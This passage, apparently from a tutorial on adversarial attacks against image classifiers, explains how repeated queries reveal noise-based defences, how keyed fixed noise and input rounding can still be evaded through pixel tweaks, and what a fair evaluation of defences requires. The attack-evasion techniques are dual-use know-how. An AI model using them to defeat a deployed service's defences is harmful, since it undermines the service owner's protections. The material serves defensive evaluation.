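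Attackers can also repeat a query to detect a defence that adds noise only at low confidence. If the noise flips a quarter of the labels, the answers to ten identical queries will disagree at least once about 94% of the time. Confident queries always get the same label, so an attacker who sees a disagreement knows that the confidence is below the threshold. Even an attacker who sees only labels can map the uncertain region this way, using ten queries per point.

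The owner can respond by computing the noise from the input with a secret key, so the same input always gets the same noise. Repeating a query then reveals nothing new. This also helps honest customers, who would get the same answer each time they submit the same scan.

If the noise is fixed for each image, an attacker can get new noise by changing one pixel by a single step. The owner could round the pixel values first, as Blacklight does, so that nearby images share the same noise. But shared noise can cancel when the attacker compares those images. For example, if it raises both reported margins by 0.05, the difference between them is still exact. Finer rounding makes shared noise less likely, but it lets the attacker average over near-copies. Fixed noise therefore works best alongside a system that detects large numbers of near-copies. Zimmer and colleagues drew fresh noise for each query,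 so their results don't show how well a confidence trigger would work with fixed noise.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs an attacker who knows about the defence and has tried seriously to beat it. Carlini and Wagner recommend strong iterative attacks, because many detectors that catch one-step attacks fail against better ones. They also advise testing on more than MNIST, because some defences work there for reasons that don't carry over to other datasets. For instance, one detector worked because the pixels at the edges of MNIST images are almost always black, and attacks usually changed those pixels.

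An attack can also fail because of a mistake in the test. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax in the code of every earlier paper they examined, and it made the attacks weaker than intended. They suggest checking for such mistakes by increasing the permitted change until the attack succeeds. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so if the attack still fails, the test is probably faulty.

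A test of a query-based attack should also set a query budget that counts repeats and refused queries. Because noise mainly slows an attacker down, results at several budgets are more informative than results at one. The researchers should record the uncertainty of every query in the search, because the score for the finished example doesn't show when the owner could have noticed the attack. They should also let the attacker try examples made on a copy of the model.

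Carlini and Wagner suggest that evaluations of detectors report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. A large service would also need results at lower false positive rates. Measuring a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 honest queries. These should include the half-filled bubbles and blurred photographs that real customers send. Researchers should fix the threshold before they see the test results.

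The number of attacked images matters just as much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference between two robust accuracies near 50%, a study needs about 1,100 images per defence, assuming independent errors. Testing both defences on the same images can reduce that number. With 100 images per defence, as in several of the tests described earlier, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.
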